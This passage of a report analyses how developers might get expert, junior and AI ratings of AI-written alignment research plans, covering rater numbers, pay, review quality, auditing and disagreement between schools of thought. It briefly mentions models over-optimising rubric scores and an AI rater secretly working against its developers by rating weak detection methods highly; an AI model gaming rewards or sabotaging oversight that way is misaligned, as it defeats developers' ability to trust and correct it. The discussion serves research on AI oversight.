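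Shlegeris also distinguishes between throughput, the number of ratings a budget can buy, and latency, how long the ratings take to arrive. Latency matters when ratings have to be collected during training. Thirty experts who each wrote five reports a day would need ten working days for a batch of 1,500, and on Ye and Benton's schedule the model would need a new batch every 250 steps. A developer could keep training while the experts read, but the ratings would then apply to an older version of the model. Smaller, more frequent batches would shorten the wait but might make each update of the reward model less accurate.

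### Learning from what experts have already written

Published work can also show what experts value, and using it takes no new ratings. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) use it in *Aligning Autoresearch* to teach an AI to write rubrics, so that experts don't have to. They remove a section from a good paper, have a model write a replacement, and assume that the human original is better. An AI then rewrites the instructions for generating rubrics until the rubrics score the original above the replacement. The writing model trains on these rubrics, and the process repeats with its improved writing.

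Without such rubrics, AI judges ranked the sections in the wrong order. In direct comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 preferred AI-written sections to the human originals 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. With ordinary AI-written rubrics, they preferred the AI-written section every time. Those rubrics mostly listed points from the paper, so they rewarded sections that tried to summarise everything.

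Learning better rubrics took only 13 papers, eight for training and five for testing. On the test papers, the human sections scored 4.2 points below the AI's under the original rubrics and 2.8 points above them under the learned ones. The gap between human and AI writing was wider for well-written papers than for poorly written ones, which suggests the rubrics measured quality and didn't just detect human authors.

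Over-optimisation happened here too. After one round of training, the model's score on the first set of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, where 10 is the score of the human originals. On a second set, which it hadn't trained on, the score fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets restored the second score to its earlier level. In a similar experiment on stories, the trained model's sentences grew to an average of 27 words, compared with 17 in the human originals, and the rubric scores didn't reflect the problem. Li and colleagues corrected most of it by adding a reward from a program that measured features such as sentence length.

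The researchers then compared the trained model's sections with the original model's in a blind test on their own papers. They preferred the trained model's 16 times out of 18. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the judges had developed the method. Results were weaker on Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, possibly because the AI judge used in training was too weak.

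The method hasn't been tested on the quality of research. A model that fills in a missing section can already see the rest of the paper, including its question and method, so the rubrics mostly reward clear and selective writing. To build rubrics for research plans, a developer could collect strong proposals by alignment researchers and have the model write its own for the same questions. But the rubrics would end up scoring human proposals higher even where the model's were better, and the developer would need experts to identify those cases.

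## How many people can rate alignment research, and what does their time cost?

Few people know enough about alignment to judge research plans, and most of them already have full-time jobs in the field. They would have to put off other work to rate thousands of plans, but Opus can rate that many without doing so.

### The size of the field

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Technical AI safety is slightly broader than alignment research because it also covers topics such as security. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, from April 2026, gives a similar figure for 2025 and about 100 for when OpenAI introduced GPT-1.

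The 2025 figure comes from a list of about 70 organisations, with staff numbers estimated largely from their websites. Some entries make the total too high. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and another 48 people work for MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which mainly run training programmes and shared offices. But the list leaves out several Chinese groups and many academics whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organisations.

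The count is probably least accurate for the large AI companies. It includes 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026), the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources and found 373 safety staff at these companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low. But Glass.ai also counted people who protect users from harm, participants in bug bounty schemes and fellows on temporary contracts, and many people in these groups probably couldn't judge an alignment proposal.

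Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 count in 2026. If the field kept growing by 21% a year, its average rate since 2010, it would now have about 750 people.

Only some of them could judge work in any one subfield. Adding up the 2025 list by subfield gives a rough idea of how many specialists there are:

| Subfield | What it studies | People | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models work internally | 122 | 20% |
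| Evaluations | Whether models have dangerous abilities or tendencies | 100 | 16% |
| AI control | How to use an AI safely even if it is working against its developers | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of agents | 8 | 1% |

These shares are crude because the list puts each organisation in a single subfield. It counts all 40 Anthropic staff it includes as interpretability researchers, for example, although some work on other topics. Researchers can also judge work in subfields close to their own. Still, a developer who wants specialists might have a hundred people to ask in one subfield and about ten in another.

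Even fewer are senior. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes a fellowship that places about 120 junior researchers with about 100 mentors in each cohort. The senior pool is probably larger than 100, since some senior researchers don't mentor for MATS, but the figure gives a rough idea of its size. There are many more junior researchers, though they may not rate as well as their mentors. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are likely to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number on the 2025 list.

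### What reviewers earn

The Alignment Journal, a new academic journal for the field, is the best guide to the price of reviewing alignment research. Its founders think that traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in alignment, and that machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular work there usually gets deep expert review. The founders hope to do better by choosing reviewers from the whole research community and paying them.

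In April 2026 they planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, or about $3,000 per paper. Their proposed starting rate was $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered in three weeks, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered in two weeks with the summary, would earn $1,500. For the proceedings of an earlier conference, ODYSSEY, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one.

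The founders consider $3,000 reasonable because a typical research paper in the US costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI-written plans, which cost very little to produce, so almost all of the money would be spent on judging them.

The Alignment Journal's rates are also for a particular kind of work. The journal wants claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as theorems or precise conceptual arguments, and it will reject most purely empirical work without review. It began inviting selected authors to submit papers ahead of a general opening planned for October 2026. Checking a theorem may take longer than judging a plan for a one-week experiment.

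The Unjournal, a nonprofit that commissions public evaluations of research, mostly in the social sciences, pays less. Its *For prospective evaluators* lists pay of $200 to $400 per evaluation. In August 2025 it cut its target for average pay from $450 to $350 because of funding concerns. The Unjournal estimates that each additional package of evaluations costs about $1,700, of which evaluators' fees are only a part.

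AI companies' salaries show what the same hours are worth to them. Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, a South Korean news report on hiring for AI safety, lists $350,000 to $500,000 a year for alignment researchers and engineers at Anthropic. OpenAI offers $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity for a related role. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reports a stipend of $3,850 a week in the US for junior researchers.

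Comparing these rates requires knowing how long a review takes. Reinstein (2025) reports in *Inside The Unjournal* that evaluators spend an average of 9.6 hours on an evaluation, with a median of 8 and a range of 3 to 32. In *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey of academic reviewers, the median first review took 4 hours, at a wage cost of $179. In 2021, reviewers for ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, estimated an average of 3 hours per review.

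| Work | Assumed time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation for The Unjournal at the $350 target | 9.6 hours | $36 |
| Academic review, at the reviewer's own wage | 4 hours | $45 |
| Review for the Alignment Journal, $600 to $1,500 | 8 hours | $75–$188 |
| Anthropic fellowship | 40 hours a week | $96 |
| Alignment research at Anthropic | 1,800 hours a year | $194–$278 |

Even the journal's best-paid reviewers would probably earn less per hour than a researcher at Anthropic, unless they worked quickly. They must have motives besides money, and reviewers in other fields have long worked unpaid. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimate that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. But a company that wants ratings for its own training runs may be less able than a journal to rely on goodwill.

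### An illustrative budget

Suppose a developer wants experts to rate 7,500 plans, enough for the initial ratings and three later batches on Ye and Benton's schedule. One hour per rating seems realistic for a short plan, since Goel and colleagues gave their experts 45 minutes to compare two. Five hours would let an expert check the related literature and write a detailed report.

The table assumes that a year's work is 1,800 hours and that an hour of expert time costs $200, which is near the bottom of the salary range. It compares the hours with the whole field of 600 people and with a pool of 100 senior researchers. These numbers are illustrative.

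| Raters per plan | Hours per rating | Total hours | Share of 600 people's year | Share of 100 people's year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plus a second for a tenth of plans | 1 | 8,250 | 0.8% | 5% | $1.65 million |
| 3 | 1 | 22,500 | 2% | 13% | $4.5 million |
| 3 | 5 | 112,500 | 10% | 63% | $22.5 million |
| 8 | 5 | 300,000 | 28% | 167% | $60 million |

For a large AI company, finding enough rater hours is probably a bigger problem than paying for them, especially if the raters have to be specialists. Three one-hour ratings per plan would take about 10% of the annual working hours of the 122 people listed under interpretability. For AI control, the same ratings would take more hours than the 11 listed specialists work in a year combined.

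A developer can therefore get only brief ratings from one or a few people per plan, unless it uses far fewer plans. One rater per plan is also usually the most efficient choice for training. At one hour per rating, a run that needed 50,000 human ratings, the illustrative figure for matching Opus's precision, would take about 5% of the field's working time for a year.

### Lost research and reused ratings

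The people who could rate plans also do alignment research and supervise junior researchers, so rating takes time from that work. For the most senior people, the lost work is probably worth more than their salaries suggest. Organisations already find experienced researchers hard to hire, and the shortage limits how many junior researchers they can take on, since juniors need supervision. With 100 raters, giving each plan three one-hour ratings would take 225 hours a year from each rater. If a mentor gives up that much time, some fellows may go without a mentor.

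Higher pay won't solve this quickly. It can persuade researchers to spend more time rating, but training new ones takes years. Demand for AI safety roles also rose by 91% in a year, according to LinkedIn data in the Segye Ilbo report.

The main reply is that a rating for training is useful many times over. When a mentor comments on one fellow's plan, the comment improves that plan and perhaps the fellow's later work. When an expert rates a plan for a training run, the rating can slightly improve every plan that the model writes afterwards. The ratings are worth their cost if

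N × g > H

where H is the number of hours that experts spend rating, N the number of the trained model's plans that someone carries out, and g the hours of work that training saves per plan. Only plans that someone carries out count, because a better plan that nobody uses saves nothing.

For plans that need a 40-hour week of an engineer's time, as Ye and Benton's do, g is 4 hours if training prevents one wasted week in every ten plans. It would then take 5,625 plans to save the 22,500 hours spent on ratings. If 600 people each worked 45 weeks a year and did nothing else, they could carry out 27,000 plans a year, so 5,625 would take them about two and a half months. Saving the 300,000 hours in the largest ratings budget would take 75,000 plans, or almost three years of the field's work.

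If AI agents carry out the plans, N could be much larger, but each wasted week would use up computing power instead of an engineer's time. On Ye and Benton's budget of $30,000 a month, a week costs about $7,000, so preventing one wasted week per ten plans saves about $700 per plan. The $4.5 million budget would then break even after about 6,400 plans, and the $60 million budget after about 86,000.

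These calculations support a modest budget, but they depend entirely on g, which nobody seems to have measured. If the ratings only taught the model to write plans that look better, g would be zero and no amount of reuse would recover the cost. If the raters shared a mistaken preference, g could even be negative. The formula also treats an engineer's hour as equal to a senior researcher's, which understates the cost of the ratings.

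Ratings go out of date as the model changes, so the developer has to pay for new ones. Experts' written reports may stay useful longer than their scores, because a developer could use them to train a reward model for the next generation of AI.

The value of the ratings also depends on how much alignment research AI systems will do. According to Transformer, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI systems can improve themselves. In that case N would be very large, and even a small g could justify a lot of rating. But if AI systems mostly do crisp tasks that a program can score, as Leike expects for much of the field, the ratings would affect fewer plans.

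The developer can also reduce the cost by collecting ratings of work that experts already have to read. A mentor who reviews an AI-drafted plan for a fellow's project could add a score in a few minutes. These ratings would only cover plans good enough to reach a mentor, so the developer would still have to pay for ratings of weaker ones.

### Who declines, and who gets tired

Some experts can't accept payment. The Alignment Journal's founders expect this to apply to most reviewers who work for government organisations, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and to foreign graduate students on education visas. The institute employs half of the 100 people listed under evaluations, so a developer that relied on pay could fail to recruit much of that subfield. The founders plan to let such reviewers donate their fee to a nonprofit, but they think this is a much weaker incentive.

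Others are too busy. The medical journal Critical Care Medicine sent a median of five invitations per manuscript during a trial in 2023 and 2024, even though it offered $250 per review in alternate two-week periods. *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), a blog post, describes trials in which paid reviewers worked faster and wrote good reports, but questions whether payment would work on a larger scale. Few journals have tried paying reviewers. In Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026), Jonas Kunst, who founded a publisher that pays its reviewers and editors, calls it an "uphill battle".

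Paying raters can also change who takes part. The Unjournal's *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* argues that unpaid reviewing puts an unfair burden on generous academics and is less attractive to those without tenure. Payment might therefore bring in more junior and independent researchers, while highly paid people have less reason to accept. If the two groups value different kinds of research, the reward will reflect the views of those who took part, and the developer won't know how the others would have rated the work.

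In the *Scientific sinkhole* survey, the typical reviewer spent about 30 hours a year on reviews, including second reviews of revised papers. Three one-hour ratings per plan would take slightly more than that, 38 hours, from each of 600 people, but 225 hours from each of 100 senior researchers. The Alignment Journal's founders think researchers should spend between none and a quarter of their working time on reviewing, and that it would be bad if anyone reviewed full-time and stopped doing research. A quarter of an 1,800-hour working year is 450 hours, less than the 500 hours that the largest budget would require from each of the 600 people.

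Reviewers seem to tire of forms sooner than of reading. Some of The Unjournal's evaluators complained that its questionnaire was annoying after writing a report, though about two thirds of those who answered the question were willing to evaluate a revised version of the paper. ODYSSEY's reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors afterwards. Neither organisation measured whether scores became less reliable as reviewers tired. A developer could test this by having raters unknowingly rescore a few plans from their first week a month later, and comparing the scores.

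## Can junior researchers or AI systems replace senior raters?

Senior alignment researchers are the scarcest raters, so a developer will want to know how much of the rating others could do. There are many more junior researchers, and an AI system can review a paper for less than a dollar.

### Novices who earned their place

The best evidence on junior reviewers comes from ICML 2020. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah et al., 2020) tested whether people the conference would normally turn away could write good reviews. In a trial run, 200 master's and junior PhD students, nearly all from five leading US universities, volunteered to review one paper each, and 134 handed in a review. The papers' authors and the organisers judged the text of the reviews, ignoring the scores, and the organisers invited the 52 best reviewers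 to join ICML. Only 12% of the 52 met ICML's usual requirements for volunteer reviewers.

At the conference, each novice was the fourth reviewer on three papers. A senior researcher answered their questions, and the organisers pointed out common faults in their first drafts, such as criticising the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 novices took about half as much work as serving as an area chair. The area chairs, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, then rated the quality of each review from 1 to 3. The novices averaged 2.26, compared with 2.11 for the mostly senior reviewers the organisers invited and 2.02 for volunteers who met the requirements. Other reviewers from the same five universities averaged 2.11, so the novices' universities don't explain their lead.

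The novices had some advantages. They reviewed three papers each, while the other reviewers averaged 5.4, and they got papers that better matched their interests. Their reviews were also two thirds longer, and the area chairs, who had no definition of quality, may have rewarded length. Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that selected and mentored novices can add to a pool of experienced reviewers but can't replace it.

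Nobody tested whether the novices' scores were right, which is the bigger limitation for using them as a reward. The novices gave papers an average of 3.34 out of 6, close to everyone else's 3.25, but similar averages don't show that they gave better papers higher scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking selected juniors to write criticism than for training on their scores.

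### What experience adds

Experience seems to predict review quality only weakly. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an analysis of NeurIPS 2016 that found no significant difference in scores or agreement between reviewers the organisers had picked and reviewers they had recruited from among the authors, 70% of whom were PhD students. At NeurIPS 2020, people new to reviewing for big conferences seemed to write better reviews than experienced reviewers, possibly because they put in more effort. However, Patat and colleagues concluded from a 2019 experiment that graduate students seemed unable to give very useful comments.

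These comparisons don't separate the parts of a reviewer's job. A trained junior can check whether the code does what the plan says, whether an experiment has a control, and whether the data support a claim. Other people can confirm these answers, so a senior researcher can quickly check a few. Judging whether a question is worth asking seems to depend more on experience, such as knowing which similar projects failed and what other researchers would do with the result. Stelmakh and colleagues mention a similar division, in which juniors examine technical details such as proofs and seniors judge impact.

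The evidence that seniors are better at judging importance is thin, though. A developer could test this claim by having juniors and seniors predict how useful a set of planned experiments will be, then running the experiments and comparing the predictions with the results.

If juniors are only noisier than seniors, the developer can make up for it by using more of them. Suppose one senior rating has a reliability of 0.25 and one junior rating 0.15. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two junior ratings has a reliability of about 0.26, so two juniors are about as good as one senior. At the Anthropic fellowship's rate of $96 an hour each, two juniors would cost about as much as one of Anthropic's lower-paid alignment researchers, so using juniors would save senior time but not money. But if juniors share a mistaken preference, such as for the methods their fellowship taught them,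 hiring more of them won't correct it.

### AI help for human raters

AI can also help raters without replacing them. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial of such help, run at ICLR 2025. The team's system read reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers, looking for vague criticism, questions the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The organisers randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it.

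Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, but all 100 came from reviewers who had followed most of the suggestions. Reviewers who revised added an average of 80 words.

The feedback had little effect on the verdicts. The average change in scores was about the same in both groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with feedback on at least one review and 30.8% of those with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The system wasn't designed to suggest new criticisms, and it rarely told reviewers they had misread the paper, because it had to be certain first. This kind of feedback is therefore more useful to developers who train a reward model on written reports than to those who use only scores.

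AAAI-26, another large AI conference, went further and gave every paper a full AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. The reviews were clearly labelled, contained no score or recommendation, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews.

In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest lead was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and contained more technical errors. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI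 review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 faults that an AI had planted in published papers. Another AI judged whether each review identified the fault. The table compares the full system, which examined a paper in several stages and then criticised its own draft, with a single request to an AI for a review.

| Area of the planted fault | Found by a single request | Found by the full system |
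|---|---|---|
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation of the method | 52% | 75% |
| Story of the paper | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The system was weakest on significance, and its poor judgement of novelty and significance was also the most common complaint in the survey's written comments. Part of the problem was deciding what to report, since the stage that examined significance caught 53% of the significance faults, but the final review left out some of those it caught.

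AI judges of research ideas have a similar weakness. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare ideas from conference papers, it agreed with the reviewers' scores on 83% of pairs for soundness but only 70% for size of contribution. AI systems therefore seem most useful for checks that a trained junior could do.

### Can AI rate research alone?

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is a free service that searches for related papers and writes a review. *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, by Jiang and Ng, describes a version that also gives a score. It rates a paper on seven aspects, such as originality and the soundness of the experiments, and combines the ratings with a formula. Jiang and Ng fitted the formula to human scores for 150 ICLR 2025 submissions and tested it on 147 others. The rank correlation between the AI's score and one human reviewer's was 0.42, compared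 with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

The Unjournal found something similar in a small, preliminary comparison. According to the Alignment Journal, overall ratings from the strongest models the Unjournal tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings did with one another.

Jiang and Ng take their result as a sign that the system is approaching human-level performance. It may be, but two raters can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the research. Suppose the variance of a human reviewer's scores is 100, of which 20 comes from the quality of the research, 21 from how polished the writing is, and 59 from the reviewer's particular opinions. Two reviewers have only the first two parts in common, so their correlation is 41/100, or 0.41. An AI that measured polish perfectly and ignored the research would have a correlation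 with one human reviewer of

√(21/100) ≈ 0.46

It would agree with reviewers better than they agree with one another, and its scores would say nothing about quality.

Averaging also helps human ratings more than AI ratings. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.41, one reviewer's score has a correlation of about √0.41 = 0.64 with the average opinion of very many reviewers. The AI's score, which has a correlation of 0.42 with one reviewer's, would have a correlation of about 0.42/0.64 = 0.66 with that average. The average score of four people would reach 0.86, because their errors partly cancel. Four runs of the AI might stay close to 0.66, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

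The correlation could also fall during training, because the model would learn to please this particular reviewer, and most of the conference papers were not written to do that.

A more direct test is to judge reviewers' individual criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They decided whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On average, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48% for each paper's best human reviewer and 36% for its worst. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best human.

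Between 82% and 86% of the three AI systems' criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewers. The AI systems still did better overall because their correct criticisms were more often significant. They may have been more selective, since each could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine.

The results are less encouraging for a panel made up only of AI systems. Criticisms of the same paper from two AI systems made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for criticisms from two people. Three AI systems together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same point as only 46% of them. If a developer replaced three experts with three AI systems, about half of what the experts would have noticed would be missing from the reward.

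### AI raters and AI-written research

AI raters may also prefer work written by AI. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. This doesn't prove bias, because the AI papers may have been better. The experiment by Li and colleagues is more worrying, because its AI judges usually preferred AI-written sections to the originals from good human papers.

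Some of this preference could come from style. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on ICLR 2026 papers rewritten to sound more or less confident, and nearly all the reviewers gave the confident versions significantly higher scores. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviewers also generally give higher ratings than people do. Higher ratings for every plan do no harm in Ye and Benton's loop, but a preference for confident wording would train the model to understate its uncertainty, which is a problem in research on whether AI systems are safe.

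When an AI both advises on research and grades it, a rising score may only show that the researcher has followed the advice. In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma et al., 2026), an AI agent revised 30 ICLR papers, most of them rejected, over five rounds. The agent ran new experiments in response to an AI reviewer, and the same reviewer then scored each new version. Scores rose much more than when the agent worked from a fixed set of instructions.

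To check that the rising scores weren't a quirk of their own reviewer, Vats and colleagues had the Stanford reviewer score the same versions, and its scores rose too. This is useful evidence, but it can't rule out preferences that both AI reviewers share. Vats and colleagues report that the agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. The second figure is low partly because the agent had to keep each paper's central contribution. Even so, a developer who looked only at the rising scores might not notice that the ideas had hardly improved.

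The circularity of using AI raters is worse for alignment research, because the developer would have to trust the AI to get research on whether to trust it. If the rater and the model in training have similar training data, they may share a mistaken assumption about how AI systems behave, and the rater would then reward research that repeats it. A rater that was secretly working against its developers could also give high ratings to methods that would fail to detect this.

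### Seniors as auditors

A developer can still have juniors and AI systems do most of the rating if senior researchers measure how wrong those ratings are. Suppose juniors or an AI rate all of 7,500 plans, and seniors rate a random 5% of them, or 375. At an hour per plan, 100 seniors would each spend less than four hours, instead of the 75 hours each would need to rate every plan.

The seniors should score the plans before they see anyone else's rating. The Alignment Journal intends to do this with AI reports, which reviewers will see only after they submit their own. Its founders accept that this may waste some time if the AI has found a problem the reviewer would have wanted to discuss, but they think that is better than reviewers anchoring on the AI's report. The audit also needs independent scores, because a senior who moves towards the AI's score makes the AI look more accurate than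 it is.

The audit can then correct the cheaper ratings. Suppose the AI scores confidently worded plans 8 points higher on average than the seniors do, and cautiously worded plans 2 points higher. Subtracting 8 points from the AI's scores for the confident plans and 2 from its scores for the cautious ones removes the 6-point advantage for sounding confident. If the gap between an AI score and a senior score has a standard deviation of 15 points, auditing about 190 plans of each kind gives each average gap to within about 2 points. This only works for biases that the developer thinks to look for. A gap on a single plan also doesn't show that the AI was wrong, because one senior's rating isn't very reliable either.

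If the AI or the juniors decide which plans seniors see, the random sample has to include rejected plans, because seniors can't find good plans that were wrongly rejected by reading only the ones that passed. Suppose the filter rejects 6,000 plans, and seniors read 300 of these and find 6 good ones. That is 2%, which suggests that the filter rejected about 120 good plans, although the true number could be anywhere from about 55 to 260.

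For yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a plan has a fatal flaw, the audit can measure how often the AI catches real flaws (its sensitivity) and how often it correctly clears sound plans (its specificity). The true share of flawed plans is then

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Kim and colleagues used this correction when they had an AI judge whether pairs of criticisms made the same point. On 164 pairs they had labelled by hand, the judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. If an AI with the same error rates flagged 5% of plans as fatally flawed, only about 2.1% of plans would actually be fatally flawed, and nearly two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

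The correction becomes unreliable when flaws are rare. If the AI's specificity were 95%, the estimated share of flawed plans would be zero, and if it were 98%, the estimate would be about 3.5%. A small audit can't distinguish 95% from 98%, so a developer looking for rare but serious faults needs either a much larger audit or senior raters to check every flag.

Senior raters also have to repeat the audit during training, because the model will learn to exploit whatever errors junior or AI raters miss. Auditing works less well for safety assessments, where there may be only one document to rate, and for conceptual arguments, where senior raters may disagree about whether the AI has made a mistake.

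## How does the score change with the school of thought the raters come from?

Senior researchers can check the ratings of juniors and AI systems, but they also disagree with one another, partly about what alignment research should achieve. A researcher who expects future AI systems to resemble today's may give top marks to an experiment that a colleague considers irrelevant. If these differences follow schools of thought, the reward depends on how many raters the developer recruits from each.

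### The main schools

Researchers who work on current models regard those models as the best available evidence about future ones. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) summarises the assumptions behind much of this work, which are that AI progress will be fairly smooth, that models learn to see the world in roughly human terms, and that a model will find it hard to deceive its developers without practice. If that is right, developers can find each fault, correct it and apply the lesson to the next model. These researchers therefore count a measured improvement in a real model as progress, such as fewer lies in an audit. Some empirical researchers trust models much less. Those who work on AI control count it as progress when their safeguards stop more of a model's attempts at sabotage.

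Interpretability researchers want to know how a model produces its behaviour, because a model that passes every test may still act differently in a new situation. They break the network into parts, work out what each part computes, and alter a part to see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. They count an explanation that passes this check as progress, even if it hasn't yet made any model safer.

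Theorists look for results that would hold for any sufficiently capable system, including ones nobody has built. Those in agent foundations ask how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or how it could trust a successor more intelligent than it is. Others want AI systems whose outputs come with a proof that they meet a formal specification. Theorists count a clearer definition or a proof that some approach must fail as progress, even without an experiment.

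Some researchers, most famously Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that no refinement of present methods could make a superintelligent AI safe. In their view, training rewards good behaviour, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training, and a system able to outwit its overseers would pass their tests whatever its goals were. They would count a fundamentally different way of building AI, or an agreement not to build superintelligent AI, as progress. They may even see better test results on current models as harmful, because the results can make people feel safe.

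Many researchers have views from more than one school. Control researchers, for example, share some of the pessimists' suspicion but use empirical methods.

### A disputed agenda

Work on sparse autoencoders shows how two groups can judge the same research differently. A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and each number can help represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few "features", each ideally standing for one concept.

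Supporters hope to split a model's activity into its basic components and use them to spot deception and other misbehaviour. Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 people work on this agenda and lists its funders as "everyone, roughly". But in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Downstream tasks are practical uses of the components, and the title shows that the team planned to put less effort into the method.

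The critics were interpretability researchers themselves, but they applied the empirical school's test of whether a method helps with a practical problem. Neel Nanda and other DeepMind researchers later argued for this approach more generally in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Suppose an AI writes a plan to train a sparse autoencoder on a new model and catalogue the features it finds. A supporter of such work might give the plan a 5 out of 5, because the catalogue could help later researchers find signs of deception. A pragmatic researcher might give it a 2, because nothing in the plan would show whether the features are useful. They could give these scores even if they agreed on every fact about the plan.

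### What surveys have measured

The clearest figures on disagreement come from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas' importance from 1 to 5. The 53 who took part rated about ten areas each, choosing subjects they knew. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

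The report gives the mean and variance of the ratings for some areas. Since ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and each area had few raters, readers can use these two figures to work out the individual ratings almost exactly.

| Area | Raters | Mean | Variance | Ratings that fit these figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 0.50 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
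| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 8 | 4.38 | 0.55 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Interpretability foundations | 8 | 3.38 | 2.55 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 or 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 7 | 3.43 | 2.95 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5 or 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 |

Feature and circuit analysis is the area closest to sparse autoencoders. None of its seven raters was neutral, so the mean of 3.43 does not reflect any rater's view. Mostly the same people probably rated all three interpretability areas, because respondents picked a broad category and then saw every area within it. They agreed that applying interpretability was important but were divided over the more basic work.

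This split is therefore among people who all claimed expertise in interpretability, and O'Brien and colleagues did not record which school anyone belonged to. The contrast with AI agents is partly due to selection, since these are among the most and least divisive of the 76 areas with enough ratings to analyse. A mean of 4.67 is also close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for ratings to differ. Each area had seven to nine raters, so replacing two or three of them could have changed the result.

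Theoretical work scored lower than applied work. Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, had a mean importance of 3.55, and decision theory had 3.70. The survey also asked whether $10 million over two years would lead to measurable advances, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this question puts long-term research at a disadvantage. A developer who asks raters whether a plan will soon produce measurable results favours some schools of thought, whichever raters they recruit.

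*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports a similar order of preference among about 125 alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 by the company AE Studio. The respondents were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, followed by methods for training current models to behave well. They were less excited about having AI solve alignment, and least excited about theory. They also predicted this order very well.

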